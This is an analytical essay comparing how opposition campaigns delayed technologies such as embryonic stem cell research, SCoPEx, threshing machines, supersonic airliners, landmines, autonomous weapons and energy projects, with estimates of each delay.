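Human embryonic stem cells can turn into any type of cell in the body, so scientists hoped to use them to repair damaged tissue. James Thomson of the University of Wisconsin first isolated them in 1998. The biotechnology company Geron paid for the work, because Congress had barred federal funding for research that destroys human embryos.

Catholic bishops, the Southern Baptist Convention and other opponents of abortion believed that destroying an embryo for its stem cells killed a human being. In August 2000 the Clinton administration decided to fund research on the cells as long as no federal money had paid for extracting them. A Christian adoption agency sued to stop the plan, and in July 2001 Pope John Paul II personally urged President George W. Bush to reject embryo research. The next month Bush announced a compromise that limited federal funding to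 research on existing cell lines, which are populations of cells that keep dividing in a laboratory. Scientists could still use private or state money to study new ones.

Bush's policy led to the first federal grants for this research, so it looks generous compared with the years before 2001. A better comparison is Clinton's plan, which would have let scientists use new lines as well as older ones. Most of the older lines contained mouse cells, which made them unsuitable for treating patients.

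Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, estimated how much research the United States lost. They counted the papers that cited 16 important early papers on human embryonic stem cells each year through 2007, separating American work from the rest. They did the same for 51 papers on RNA interference, a method of switching off genes. American scientists had also pioneered that field in 1998, but it faced no comparable political dispute. If the American share of citing papers fell further for stem cells than for RNA interference, they took the difference as their estimate of the policy's effect.

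| Period | American stem cell output compared with the expected level |
|---|---|
| 2001 | 51% lower |
| 2002–2003 | 59% lower |
| 2004–2007 | 29% lower on average, with no clear gap by 2007 |

If the expected output had been the same every year, these losses would add up to almost three years' worth of American research. That probably overstates the policy's effect. Researchers usually take six months to a year to publish a project, so Bush's August decision can't explain much of the drop in 2001. Furman and colleagues attribute that drop to uncertainty after the 2000 election, when the new administration froze grant applications. Their method also can't distinguish a fall in American output from a surge abroad, and Britain, Israel and several Asian countries were increasing their support. When they compared the field with research on adult and animal stem cells, they found a significant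 American shortfall only in 2002 and 2003. But many laboratories worked on both, so the policy may have affected the comparison group too.

American output began to recover in 2004, five years before President Barack Obama lifted the limit. Private money probably helped most. It roughly matched federal spending on this research, which was only about $24 million in 2005, and Harvard's new stem cell institute alone had raised about $50 million by 2006. But scientists who used private money had to keep the work separate from anything the government funded. In The Scientist's *Bush and Science at Loggerheads*, Fred Gage of the Salk Institute in California said he was limiting his work in the field because he would have needed a separate laboratory, staff and equipment. Richer universities could afford this more easily. The average shortfall was about 33 percent at the top 25 American universities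 and 46 percent at other institutions.

State money arrived too late to start the recovery. California voters approved $3 billion in 2004, but no state paid for research projects until New Jersey did in December 2005. Collaboration with foreign laboratories helped sooner. Papers that Americans wrote with foreign colleagues fell below the expected level in 2001 but not afterward, while papers by Americans alone fell much further. Some of the work had in effect moved abroad, with American scientists still taking part.

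Nobody has measured how much the policy will delay a treatment. In January 2009, two months before Obama acted, Geron received federal clearance for the first clinical trial of a treatment made from these cells. Thomson's team and a Japanese team had also shown in 2007 how to make similar cells from adult skin, which reduced the need for embryos. The policy therefore probably delayed the frontier by much less than the seven and a half years it lasted, and by less than the three years of lost American output.

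### The canceled balloon flight

Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by reflecting some sunlight into space, for example with particles high in the atmosphere. Harvard scientists planned to study such particles in the Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment (SCoPEx) by releasing up to about two kilograms from a balloon and measuring how they spread. They scheduled a first flight near Kiruna, in northern Sweden, for June 2021. The Harvard Crimson reported that the flight would have tested only the equipment and released no particles.

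The Saami Council, which represents the Indigenous people of northern Scandinavia and nearby parts of Russia, objected when it learned of the plan, according to *Dimming the midnight sun?* (2023). In late February the council and Swedish environmental groups demanded that the project's advisory committee cancel the flight. In the Saami Council's *Open letter requesting cancellation of plans for geoengineering related test flights*, they warned of catastrophic risks. Other opponents said the idea distracted governments from cutting emissions. By the end of March the Swedish Space Corporation, the state-owned company that was to launch the balloon, had called off the flight jointly with Harvard.

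The council then asked Harvard to end the project. SCoPEx never flew, and Harvard announced the project's end in March 2024. The lead scientist, Frank Keutsch, said it was time to focus on other research. The opponents clearly stopped the 2021 flight, but it is less certain that they ended the project, since Harvard could have looked for another launch site.

The campaign against the balloon experiment probably did not delay anyone's ability to cool the planet by much. Even a successful flight would have tested only a balloon and its instruments. The full experiment would have released a few pounds of particles. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo, which cooled the earth by about half a degree Celsius, released roughly 15 million tons of sulfur dioxide. Deployment would also need a fleet of specialized aircraft that nobody has built, and a government willing to use it. Scientists did lose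 a chance to learn how particles spread and react near the place of release, and they could study only some of this in laboratories and computer models. Opposition to geoengineering in general may have caused more delay than this one campaign, since AI Impacts believes that climate scientists and activist groups have effectively prevented research on it. That delay is hard to measure because there is no record of the experiments that nobody proposed.

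Governments have since restricted some experiments. Mexico announced a ban in January 2023 after Make Sunsets, an American start-up, released balloons carrying sulfur dioxide there without permission. The company moved its launches to the United States. Tennessee banned solar geoengineering in 2024, and Florida and Louisiana followed in 2025, partly in response to people who believe that aircraft are already spraying chemicals in secret. In 2024 the city council of Alameda, California, stopped a University of Washington test that sprayed sea salt from the deck of a retired aircraft carrier.

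But funding for the research has grown. In 2025 a British government agency, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, committed about £57 million to studies of climate cooling, including planned small outdoor experiments on thickening Arctic sea ice and brightening clouds. Stardust, an American-Israeli company, raised $60 million that October and planned to begin testing its reflective particles inside a high-flying aircraft in 2026. Both have far more money than a balloon flight requires. The end of SCoPEx didn't prevent this investment, though there is no sign that it caused it.

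### Why one pause ended sooner than another

| | Recombinant DNA | Human embryonic stem cells | SCoPEx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratories involved | Many, in at least 15 countries | A handful in 1998, then a growing number | One |
| Dependence on public money | High: the NIH funded most American work | Moderate: private money roughly matched federal grants | Low: mainly private donors, but a state-owned launch company |
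| Scientists' support for the pause | Strong in 1974, much weaker by 1977 | Weak | Divided |
| Commercial reward | Large and close | Possibly large, but distant | Almost none |
| Result | 7-month pause, then stricter rules | Large American shortfall for 3 years, then recovery | Experiment never took place |

The number of laboratories mattered most for SCoPEx. Its opponents had to persuade only one launch company, which had little to lose by canceling. Berg's group had to persuade scientists all over the world, and succeeded because most of the field's leaders supported the pause. Asilomar, which AI researchers calling for a pause often cite as a precedent, therefore depended on a degree of agreement that outsiders can rarely create. It also gave a large say in when the pause ended to the people with the most to gain from resuming the work.

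Opponents could not always control research by controlling public money. The NIH could make universities follow its guidelines by threatening to withhold grants, but it had no such power over Genentech. Stem cell research was cheap enough for a few wealthy donors to replace much of the missing federal money. A similar funding limit would probably do more damage in a field where experiments cost billions and only governments would pay for them.

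The reasons for a restriction also affected how long it lasted. Cook-Deegan points out that scientists could measure the danger of recombinant bacteria, but no experiment could settle the moral status of an embryo. Evidence therefore helped end the restrictions on recombinant DNA, while the stem cell limit lasted until a different president took office. Opponents of geoengineering raise both kinds of objection. Some of the risks could be measured, but only through outdoor experiments like the ones they want to stop. The Saami Council also objects to any attempt to control the atmosphere, and no safety test could resolve that objection.

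## Whether competition defeats opposition to machines, airliners and weapons

Competition tends to override a campaign against a technology when refusing the technology would quickly hurt the people who decide. That happens less often than the usual argument implies, which is that a town or country will lose its trade or its wars if it refuses what its rivals are adopting. Barnett and colleagues make this argument about whole countries, and economists have made it about medieval towns. It fits many cases. Competition between towns weakened the craft guilds, and five European states have left the treaty against landmines since Russia invaded Ukraine. But riots probably kept threshing machines off some English farms for years, and the United States gave up its supersonic airliner while Britain, France and the Soviet Union were building theirs.

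### Craft guilds and competing towns

A craft guild was an association of people in one town who practiced the same trade, such as weaving. It controlled who could practice the trade there and sometimes which tools they could use. In *Spatial Competition, Innovation and Institutions* (2020), Desmet, Greif and Parente ask why England industrialized nearly two centuries before China, although China's market was much larger. They argue that skilled workers in both countries resisted machines that would lower their earnings, but that this resistance failed sooner in England because its towns competed more closely.

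In a hypothetical town, weavers make 1,000 bolts of cloth a year and sell them at cost, for 10 coins each. Together they earn 3,000 coins a year more than they could in other work. A merchant has a machine that would cut the cost of a bolt to 8 coins and put all the weavers out of work. If carrying a bolt to the next town costs 3 coins, the merchant's cloth would cost 11 coins there, too much to compete with local cloth at 10. Selling only at home, the merchant can make at most 2,000 coins a year, which is less than the 3,000 the weavers would lose. The merchant therefore can't fully compensate them, and they fight the machine.

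Suppose a better road cuts the cost of transport to a quarter of a coin. The merchant can then charge just under 9.75 coins, win the next town's 1,000 customers as well and make almost 3,500 coins, enough to pay the weavers their 3,000 and still profit. The road also makes a ban less useful to the weavers. If the next town adopts the machine first, they will lose customers to its cheaper cloth even if their own guild bans the machine. Resistance therefore benefits them only while transport costs keep out cloth from other towns.

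Desmet, Greif and Parente support the theory with historical evidence on guilds and with a model. With the strength of competition between towns set to match historical data, the model correctly predicts when each country industrialized. This is encouraging but not strong evidence, since the two countries also differed in coal, wages and government, and a model can match two dates for the wrong reasons. In an earlier study of Italian guilds from the fourteenth to the nineteenth century, Desmet and Parente found that guilds became more common as markets grew and then disappeared as markets grew further, which fits the idea that a large enough profit overcomes resistance.

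*The Economics of Guilds* (Ogilvie 2014) describes the same pressure in the Low Countries. Industry moved to the countryside, where no city could fully enforce its rules because people from many other cities also wanted to work there. Tens of thousands of textile workers outside the guilds gathered in rural zones such as Hondschoote in Flanders. Their competition weakened the urban guilds, and Leiden, the largest Dutch textile city, abolished its craft guilds.

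A ban over a larger area could last longer. The ribbon loom let one worker weave many ribbons at once, and ribbon makers across Europe campaigned against it. Karl Marx recounted in *Capital* (1867) that an imperial edict banned the loom throughout Germany in 1685, that the emperor renewed the ban in 1719, and that Saxony did not openly allow the loom until 1765. Meanwhile, merchants in the Swiss city of Basel were using the loom to build an export industry. Their success clearly did not end the German ban quickly. But officials enforced the ban unevenly, so it delayed the loom in Saxony by at most 80 years.

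### Luddites and the Swing riots

The Luddites were English textile workers who smashed machinery between 1811 and 1816. Those in Nottinghamshire broke stocking frames, a type of machine more than 200 years old, because employers were using them to make shoddy goods and cut pay. By contrast, the Yorkshire croppers, who trimmed the surface of woolen cloth with heavy hand shears, wanted to stop new machines, mainly the gig mill and the shearing frame.

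The government sent about 12,000 troops to the affected regions, Parliament made frame breaking punishable by death, and the authorities in York hanged 17 men in January 1813. The machines kept spreading. According to E. P. Thompson's *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963), the number of gig mills in Yorkshire rose from 5 to 72 between 1806 and 1817, and the number of mechanical shears rose from about 100 to 1,462. By then 1,170 of the 3,378 croppers had no work. Attacks may have delayed particular mills by months, but a fourteenfold increase in 11 years makes a long regional delay unlikely.

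Farm laborers had more success. In August 1830, workers in Kent began destroying threshing machines, which separate grain from its husks, and the revolt spread to 45 counties. People called it the Swing riots after "Captain Swing," the made-up name signed on threatening letters. Threshing by hand had supplied up to half of a laborer's winter income, and a horse-powered machine let one worker do the work of five. Rioters attacked 514 machines in the second half of 1830 alone. The army put down the revolt, and courts passed 252 death sentences, though the authorities carried out only 19.

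Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, tested whether the machines caused the unrest. They used newspaper advertisements and farm surveys to identify which of 9,674 parishes had machines. Riots broke out in 26.1 percent of parishes with a known machine and 13.6 percent of the others. But farmers may have avoided buying machines where they expected trouble, so Caprettini and Voth also used soil type as a natural experiment. Early machines were profitable only for wheat, which grew poorly in Britain's heavy clay, so parishes with lighter soil had more machines. Before 1830, soil type had no clear relation to unrest.

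By this method, each extra machine led to about 6.5 more riots between 1830 and 1832. A simple comparison gives less than 0.4. The gap is large partly because most machines are missing from the records. Rioters attacked machines in 320 parishes, but advertisements had mentioned a machine in only 36 of them. The evidence that machines caused riots is therefore much stronger than the evidence for how many riots each one caused. The link was only a third as strong in parishes near manufacturing towns, where laborers who lost their winter work could more easily find another job.

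None of this shows that the riots delayed the machines. Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé thought they did. In *Captain Swing* (1969), they wrote that threshing machines did not return on the old scale, and they judged the laborers the most effective machine breakers of the century. The abstract of an earlier version of *Rage Against the Machines* reports that adoption and patenting slowed "for decades" in areas with riots. However, the published version does not repeat that finding in its abstract or conclusions, and a record that omits so many machines before 1830 would be a weak basis for measuring later purchases.

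Farmers had good reasons to give in. Arson continued after the riots, and some magistrates had urged farmers to stop using the machines. Farmers also paid local taxes to support unemployed laborers, so replacing a man with a machine saved them less than his wage. But for the same reason, many southern farmers might have bought few machines even without the riots. Labor was also cheap in winter, early machines often broke down, and threshing oats and barley by hand cost less than by machine.

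Machine threshing revived in the south around the middle of the century, when contractors began taking portable steam engines from farm to farm. If southern farmers would otherwise have kept buying machines at the pre-1830 rate, the riots delayed machine threshing there by as much as 20 years. But labor was cheap, so farmers would probably have bought fewer machines anyway, and 5 to 15 years is a more reasonable guess for the parishes with the worst riots. The delay at the technology's frontier was about zero, because farmers in Scotland and northern England, where labor was scarcer, kept using and improving the machines.

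Northern competition did not force the southern farmers to mechanize. Threshing was a small part of the cost of growing wheat, so a farmer who did it by hand could still sell at the market price. Until 1846, tariffs also protected English farmers from cheaper foreign wheat. The Yorkshire mill owners had neither advantage, because they sold cloth in export markets and finishing it was a skilled, expensive step.

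### Automation in American ports

Dockworkers have an advantage that weavers lacked, because a shipping company can't easily send New York's cargo through another country. The International Longshoremen's Association (ILA) also represents workers at ports from Maine to Texas, so a company can't avoid the union's rules just by using the next port down the coast, which would be the equivalent of the competing town in the guild theory.

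About 45,000 members of the International Longshoremen's Association struck for three days in October 2024 over pay and automation. The contract they ratified in February 2025 runs until September 2030. It bars equipment that works without human involvement and lets employers add partly automated cranes only if they also protect jobs. The previous contract, from 2018, also barred fully automated terminals. Donald Trump, then president-elect, supported the union in December 2024, arguing that the savings from automation were not worth the harm to workers.

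Rotterdam opened the first automated container terminal in 1993, so the ILA's ports are more than 30 years behind. The union did not cause all of that gap. Dockworkers on the West Coast belong to another union, which has accepted automation since 2008. Even so, by 2024 only three terminals there, all in Los Angeles and Long Beach, had automated most of their container handling. The technology is expensive and does not always work well. In a 2018 McKinsey survey, automated ports reported operating costs 15 to 35 percent lower than before, but productivity 7 to 15 percent lower. The two ILA contracts explain at most 12 years of delay, from 2018 to 2030, and much less if few owners would have automated without them.

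When the gains were larger, the unions took a share of them. In 1960 the West Coast union agreed to let employers use new cargo-handling methods, which soon included shipping containers, in return for a $29 million fund for pensions and guaranteed pay. Containers cut the cost of loading a ship so much that employers could afford to compensate the workers, as the merchant in the hypothetical town could after the road improved.

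### The American supersonic airliner

The United States began developing a supersonic airliner because of foreign competition. Britain and France had agreed in 1962 to build Concorde, and in June 1963 the airline Pan Am said it planned to buy some. President John F. Kennedy announced an American program the next day. The government paid most of the development cost, and at the end of 1966 it chose Boeing to build two prototypes.

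An aircraft flying faster than sound drags a shock wave across the ground, which people hear as a sonic boom. In 1964 the government tested public reaction by sending military jets over Oklahoma City, making 1,253 booms in six months. At the end, 27 percent of the residents interviewed said they could not learn to live with the noise. William Shurcliff, a Harvard physicist, founded the Citizens League Against the Sonic Boom in 1967. In 1970 it joined a coalition that included the Sierra Club and Friends of the Earth. These groups also warned that exhaust from the aircraft might damage the ozone layer, which blocks ultraviolet light.

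Supporters replied that the country would lose jobs and exports. The Soviet Tu-144 had first flown in December 1968 and Concorde in March 1969. Congress ended the funding anyway in March 1971, by 215 votes to 204 in the House and 51 to 46 in the Senate. Six representatives or three senators could have reversed the result in their chamber by changing sides. The campaign had spent four years making a technical project a national issue, and it could easily have changed that many votes.

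The project looked like a poor investment, which helped its opponents. A panel of government science advisers led by the physicist Richard Garwin had recommended ending it in 1969, and many prominent economists opposed the subsidy, arguing that Boeing and the airlines would pay for the aircraft themselves if it was going to be profitable. In May 1971 the House voted to revive the program, but Boeing's chairman said that restarting it would cost at least $500 million more, and the Senate voted against it, 58 to 37.

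The rivals then built their aircraft and gained little. Pan Am and TWA dropped their options on Concorde in January 1973, before that year's oil crisis made its heavy use of fuel even more expensive. Only British Airways and Air France bought the aircraft, flying 14 between them, and the British and French governments never recovered the cost of development. The Tu-144 made 55 scheduled passenger flights before the Soviet airline withdrew it in 1978.

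Boeing's aircraft was supposed to be larger and faster than Concorde, so it might have sold better, but it would have faced the same fuel prices and objections to noise. The campaign probably stopped two prototypes, but it is much less likely to have stopped a successful airliner. It had even less effect on the frontier of passenger aviation, because Concorde began carrying passengers in 1976 without an American competitor.

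Campaigners in New York caused a delay that is easier to measure. Concorde began flying to Washington in May 1976, but the agency that runs New York's airports had banned it after protests by people who lived near Kennedy Airport. The airlines sued, the Supreme Court refused to keep the ban in place, and flights to New York began in November 1977, 18 months after the Washington flights. Residents had delayed the airlines' most valuable route, but the British and French governments had already paid for the aircraft and had strong reasons to keep fighting the ban.

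### The ban on flying supersonic over land

In 1973 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) banned civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over the United States. Maharishi (2026), in *U.S. Paves Way for Supersonic Flight Over Land*, attributes the ban to surveys showing that the public found the jets too noisy. The campaigners had helped make the noise a national issue, but the results from Oklahoma City suggest that the first regular flights would have drawn many complaints even without them.

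Foreign competition put little pressure on the American ban on supersonic flight over land because the ban applied to every airline. France could sell a supersonic airliner if the United States refused to build one, but no foreign airline could win business from an American one by flying supersonic over Kansas. Several European countries also restricted sonic booms. The bans left Concorde with ocean routes, which reduced the number of supersonic airliners any manufacturer could hope to sell. American noise rules therefore probably hurt foreign manufacturers too, which is one reason Concorde's failure is not a clean test of what supersonic airliners were worth.

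The ban had lasted 52 years when President Trump ordered the FAA in June 2025 to repeal it within 180 days and write a noise standard instead. By then, designers had found ways to reduce the sonic boom. A test aircraft built by Boom Supersonic had broken the sound barrier that January without an audible boom on the ground, and NASA was preparing an aircraft meant to produce only a quiet thump. The FAA missed the deadline. On June 30, 2026, it proposed a rule that would replace the ban with a noise limit, and the administration wants it in place by mid-2027, according to King (2026), in *Trump Administration Wants New Noise Threshold For Supersonic Planes By Mid-2027*.

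Quieter designs and a domestic company that wanted to sell them explain the order better than foreign competition does. The order mentioned American leadership, but no other country had a supersonic airliner in service in 2025. The ban gave companies almost no reason to design quieter supersonic aircraft, so it may have delayed such aircraft by decades, though nobody has a good estimate of when they would otherwise have appeared. A noise limit in 1973 would have kept Concorde from flying supersonic over land just as effectively, while giving companies a reason to design something quieter.

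### Missile defenses and blinding lasers

Campaigners have had some of their clearest successes against weapons, even though military rivalry should be harder to resist than commercial competition, since a country that falls behind can lose more than customers. In 1967 the American government decided to build Sentinel, a system of nuclear-armed missiles to shoot down incoming ones. The Soviet Union was already building a similar system around Moscow. The army picked sites near Boston, Chicago, Seattle and other cities, apparently expecting residents to be grateful for the protection.

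Many instead feared having nuclear warheads nearby. Scientists who lived in the suburbs explained the risks at public meetings, and in January 1969 a large, hostile crowd met army officers in Reading, Massachusetts. The new secretary of defense suspended work within days. In March, President Richard Nixon moved the first sites to Montana and North Dakota and changed their purpose from protecting cities to protecting American missiles. In August, the Senate came within one vote of stopping even that version.

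The protests moved the sites, but other causes did more to end the program. Many experts believed that an enemy could defeat the system cheaply with decoys and extra missiles. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting each to two sites, later reduced to one. The army finished the site in North Dakota in 1975 and shut it down within months, after Congress voted to close it. The treaty made holding back much less dangerous, because neither side had to worry that the other would soon protect all its cities.

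Campaigners stopped blinding lasers before any army had used them widely. By the early 1990s several countries were developing lasers that could permanently blind soldiers, and in 1995 a Chinese company was offering one for sale. Sweden and the Red Cross had been pressing for a ban since the 1980s. Human Rights Watch, an advocacy group, publicized the American programs in 1995, and that fall the Pentagon changed its policy and canceled a laser it was about to produce. In October 1995 governments adopted a ban as part of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty on especially cruel or indiscriminate arms.

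Armies gave up little by accepting the ban, which covers only lasers designed to blind people permanently. They kept the lasers that measure distance, guide bombs and temporarily dazzle. A rifle was also a simpler way to disable an enemy soldier. Large military powers, including the United States, Russia and China, have joined the ban. The campaign may have prevented the weapon for more than 30 years, although armies might have bought few blinding lasers even without the ban.

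### The landmine treaty and the war in Ukraine

Antipersonnel mines were harder to ban because armies had relied on them for generations. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines, a coalition of advocacy groups, first worked through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where a single country can block a decision. When those talks produced only modest limits, Canada invited governments to negotiate a complete ban outside the convention. In December 1997, 122 countries signed the resulting treaty in Ottawa. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) reports that 94 countries have since destroyed more than 55 million mines. The United States, Russia and China never joined, but for years most large countries outside the treaty largely avoided using these mines.

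The campaign against landmines sought to withdraw a technology that already existed, so its effect is better measured by how long countries went without mines than by how late mines arrived. That period is now known for the states nearest Russia. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice in June 2025 that they would leave the Mine Ban Treaty, followed by Finland in July and Poland in August, according to Human Rights Watch's *landmines action needed to reinforce ban* (2025). Each withdrawal took effect six months after notice. Lithuania had belonged to the treaty for 22 years and Poland for less than 13. Abramson (2026) points out in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* that no humanitarian disarmament treaty had lost so many members before.

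All five governments blamed Russia's invasion of Ukraine. They had watched Russia use mines on a large scale and feared they would need mines themselves to slow an attack. Ukraine is still a member but has tried to suspend the treaty for the duration of the war, which the treaty does not allow. The United States weakened the ban further in 2024 by sending Ukraine antipersonnel mines, breaking its own 32-year moratorium on exporting them (Landmine Monitor 2025). Mines and other explosives left over from war killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020.

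Norway also borders Russia but has stayed in the treaty, along with 161 other countries. Its border with Russia is short and remote, and it campaigned for the ban in the 1990s. The five governments that left took more than three years after the invasion to give notice, so the treaty somewhat delayed their return to mines even after the threat had become obvious. They had also destroyed their stocks and would have to buy or make new mines before they could lay any.

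### The campaign against autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without human intervention. A coalition called Stop Killer Robots began campaigning against them in 2013, and governments have discussed them under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) since 2014. Campaigners hoped to get these weapons banned before armies depended on them, as they had with blinding lasers.

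Opponents of autonomous weapons tried to start formal treaty negotiations at a conference in Geneva in November 2026. Austria, Brazil, Mexico and four other countries proposed talks on a binding agreement, and Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported such an agreement or were open to it. But the 128 members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons decide by consensus. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that opposition from powers including the United States and Russia prevented a mandate to negotiate a treaty. The United States preferred voluntary rules, while Russia argued that existing law was enough. Stanciuc (2026) mostly blames Russia in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*.

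The conference agreed only that experts would draft some kind of agreement in 2027 and 2028. Governments will decide afterward whether to make it binding. The Swiss ambassador who chaired the meeting called this a significant step forward, but Max Tegmark, an MIT researcher who campaigns for a treaty, complained that states had agreed to keep talking "for the 14th year." Activists cited in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) say armies have already used a few drones that can strike on their own.

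There is no sign that the campaign has delayed these weapons. It may have made some governments more cautious about removing people from decisions to fire, but nobody has measured this. Supporters of a treaty could move negotiations outside the CCW, as Canada did for landmines in 1996, and write one without Russia or the United States. Such a treaty would be less useful than the one on landmines. Most countries could give up mines without falling far behind a rival, whereas armies expect autonomy to let them fight faster and to keep weapons working when an enemy jams their radio links.

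### Commercial and military stakes

| Case | Cost of holding back while rivals went ahead | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Shearing frames in Yorkshire | Large and quick: lost cloth sales | Little or no regional delay |
| Threshing machines in southern England | Small: slightly dearer threshing | Perhaps 5 to 15 years in the worst-hit parishes |
| Automation in ILA ports | Uncertain, and shippers had few alternatives | Up to 12 years under two contracts |
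| American supersonic airliner | Feared to be large, but turned out small | Program canceled |
| Missile defense of cities | Feared to be large until the 1972 treaty | Sites moved, then closed |
| Blinding lasers | Small | Banned since 1995 |
| Landmines near Russia | Small until 2022, then possibly large | Given up for 13 to 22 years, then allowed again |
| Autonomous weapons | Possibly very large | No measurable delay |

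In commerce, a rival's adoption of a technology hurts a company only if customers can switch, and the damage usually builds up gradually. A government can reduce the damage with a tariff, as England did for wheat, or decide that the lost sales are worth less than the subsidy, as Congress did in 1971. Because the gains are in money, a company can share them with people who would otherwise resist. Commercial rivalry therefore often ends in a bargain that slows a technology or changes who profits from it.

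Governments have to judge how much a weapon matters before war tests it, because by then it would be too late to correct a mistake. This makes them reluctant to give up a weapon that might prove decisive, as does the fact that the losers in a war can't negotiate a share of the winner's gains. A limit that binds both sides, like the missile-defense treaty, can help if each side can verify the other's compliance. Satellites could count large radars and missile launchers, but they can't detect whether a drone's software still requires a person to approve an attack.

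But campaigns can stop some military technologies. Blinding lasers were easier to stop than power looms or shearing frames, because a weapon has few possible buyers and its main buyer, a government, can cancel it with one decision. Campaigns did best against weapons that soldiers could do without, and worst where officers believed, rightly or wrongly, that the next war might depend on having them. Countries also raced to build a supersonic airliner, amid warnings of national decline, but Congress could ignore this pressure partly because the worst outcome was that Americans would fly in foreign-made airplanes.

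## How long the typical delay is and what it depends on

Opponents typically delay a contested project, such as a power plant, by about a year if it goes ahead at all. The best-known national campaigns have delayed technologies by a median of about eight years, but that figure would be much lower if historians had recorded more of the campaigns that failed. Most campaigns have not delayed progress at the frontier. The long delays mostly involved technologies that people could do without and that only a few organizations could supply.

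### Samples of energy projects

Most risky projects attract little organized opposition. For their 2012 book, McAdam and Boudet studied 20 American communities where companies had proposed large energy projects that needed a federal environmental review. McAdam reports in *What Do We Know About Movement Emergence and Success?* that a movement formed in only one. Residents held 28 protests, 24 of them in that community, and police made no arrests. In almost a third of the communities, people came to see the project as a source of jobs.

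*Does Opposition Matter?* (2012), a chapter of the book, found that a lack of mobilization was enough on its own to explain why regulators approved a project. Opposition helped explain rejections only in combination with other factors. It had the least to do with whether a company eventually built the project, which depended mostly on the energy market. The length of any delay is not among the chapter's three outcomes, and its 20 communities are too few to give a reliable rate of opposition.

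Stokes, Franzblau and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence and predictors of wind energy opposition in North America*, used a much larger sample. They searched almost 36,000 news articles for lawsuits, restrictive laws, protests and hostile letters aimed at particular wind farms. Between 2000 and 2016, opponents fought 197 of 1,184 American projects (17 percent) and 41 of 231 Canadian ones (18 percent). They went to court over 68 percent of the contested American projects. The median protest drew 23 people in the United States and 34 in Canada.

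The true rate of opposition was probably higher, because the data overrepresented wind farms close to completion and a project counted as contested only if at least three articles described opposition to it. Stokes and colleagues cite a smaller study of 53 proposed wind farms in the western United States, which found public opposition to 36 percent of them, though only 8 percent faced a protest. They also checked their own data against a list from Columbia University and found 25 contested projects they had missed, 24 of which developers had canceled. Those 24 are at least a tenth of the contested American projects on the two lists combined. They don't report how long opponents delayed the other projects.

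Other researchers select only cases where there was opposition, so they can't estimate how common it is. *Movements Shaping Climate Futures* (Temper, Avila and colleagues, 2020) mapped 649 cases of resistance to fossil fuel and low-carbon energy projects. More than a quarter of the projects were canceled, suspended or delayed. *Conflicted transitions* takes a similar approach to 130 cases in Asia, Europe and North America.

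*Sources of opposition to renewable energy projects in the United States* (Susskind, Chun and colleagues, 2022) found a much higher rate of cancellation, but it studied only projects already in trouble, so its rate is weak evidence about the average contested project. Of 53 wind, solar and geothermal projects that were delayed or blocked between 2008 and 2021, developers permanently canceled 49 percent. Work resumed on 26 percent after stopping for several months or years, and 34 percent had significant delays and difficulty getting permits, with some projects falling into more than one group. The 53 projects represented almost 4,600 megawatts of potentially lost capacity, about a seventh of what American developers added in 2023.

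### How long opposition delays a project

The best measurement of delay comes from *Delayed and Approved* (Huneeus, Toro and colleagues, 2021), which examined 380 Chilean energy projects that entered environmental review between 2012 and 2017. Only ten drew protests. Their reviews lasted 780 days on average, compared with 328 days for the rest, but they were also more likely to need the longer of Chile's two types of review. After adjusting for review type, investment size and year, the difference was 239 days, or about eight months.

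This estimate is very uncertain because there were so few protests. Its standard error is 111 days, so the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from three weeks to 15 months. Much of the difference comes from three small hydroelectric plants, whose reviews took 965 to 1,514 days. The other seven contested projects averaged 565 days, less than the 647-day average for all projects that had the longer type of review.

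Long reviews may also be partly a cause of protests, since Huneeus and colleagues counted only protests that took place during a review, and a longer review gives people more time to protest. As evidence that protests cause delays, they compared two small hydroelectric plants in the same region. Indigenous Mapuche groups and a local mayor fought El Rincón, which officials rejected after 1,514 days. Nobody fought Condor, which officials approved after 827 days. But officials approved Las Nieves, another nearby plant without opposition, in 183 days. The two uncontested plants differed by 644 days, almost as much as the 687-day difference between El Rincón and Condor.

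A broader study of Chilean projects from 2009 to 2019, *Examining the effects of social protest on the environmental impact assessment process*, also finds that reviews took longer where people protested, particularly for smaller projects.

American developers report somewhat longer delays. In a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory survey, they said community opposition typically added 11 months to a solar project and 14 months to a wind project, according to Latitude Media's *Here's what's holding back solar and wind developers*. The survey covered more than 120 professionals from 62 companies, according to Latitude Media's *Local opposition is now a leading cause of canceled clean energy projects*. They had helped develop about half of the large renewable projects built in the United States from 2016 to 2023, Inside Climate News' *Community Opposition and Grid Challenges Slow the Pace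 of Renewable Efforts* reports.

These figures may be too high, because developers have some reason to blame opponents. Developers also named local ordinances and grid connection problems as major barriers, and those delays can overlap with the ones opponents cause.

Opponents permanently stop perhaps one contested project in ten. In Chile, officials approved 80 percent of the contested projects and 97 percent of the others, but the difference after adjustment was about 10 percentage points and could be due to chance. The share of cancellations in the American wind data is similar, though some developers would have canceled without opposition.

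These delays are smaller when averaged over a whole industry. If opponents add 14 months to a wind farm but fight only 17 percent of them, the average delay across all wind farms is a little over two months. The current average is probably higher, since opposition to American wind farms was already becoming more common before 2016, and 87 percent of wind developers in the survey said opposition was a bigger problem than five years earlier.

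### The historical cases compared

The historical cases cover longer delays, but they aren't a random sample. The ranges below estimate how much of each delay opponents caused. Some come from detailed evidence, such as reactor permit records. Where no better estimate exists, the range is half to all of the delay if a decision that opponents won explains most of it, and zero to all of the delay if the technology might have stalled anyway.

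| Technology and place | Campaign's means | Observed delay | Due to the campaign | Frontier delay | Restriction reversed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contested reactors, United States | Hearings, lawsuits, new safety rules | 86 months on average | 1 to 3 years | Unclear, possibly none | No national ban |
| Reactors, West Germany | Site occupations, lawsuits | 56 months on average | 1 to 3 years | Unclear, possibly none | No; last reactors closed in 2023 |
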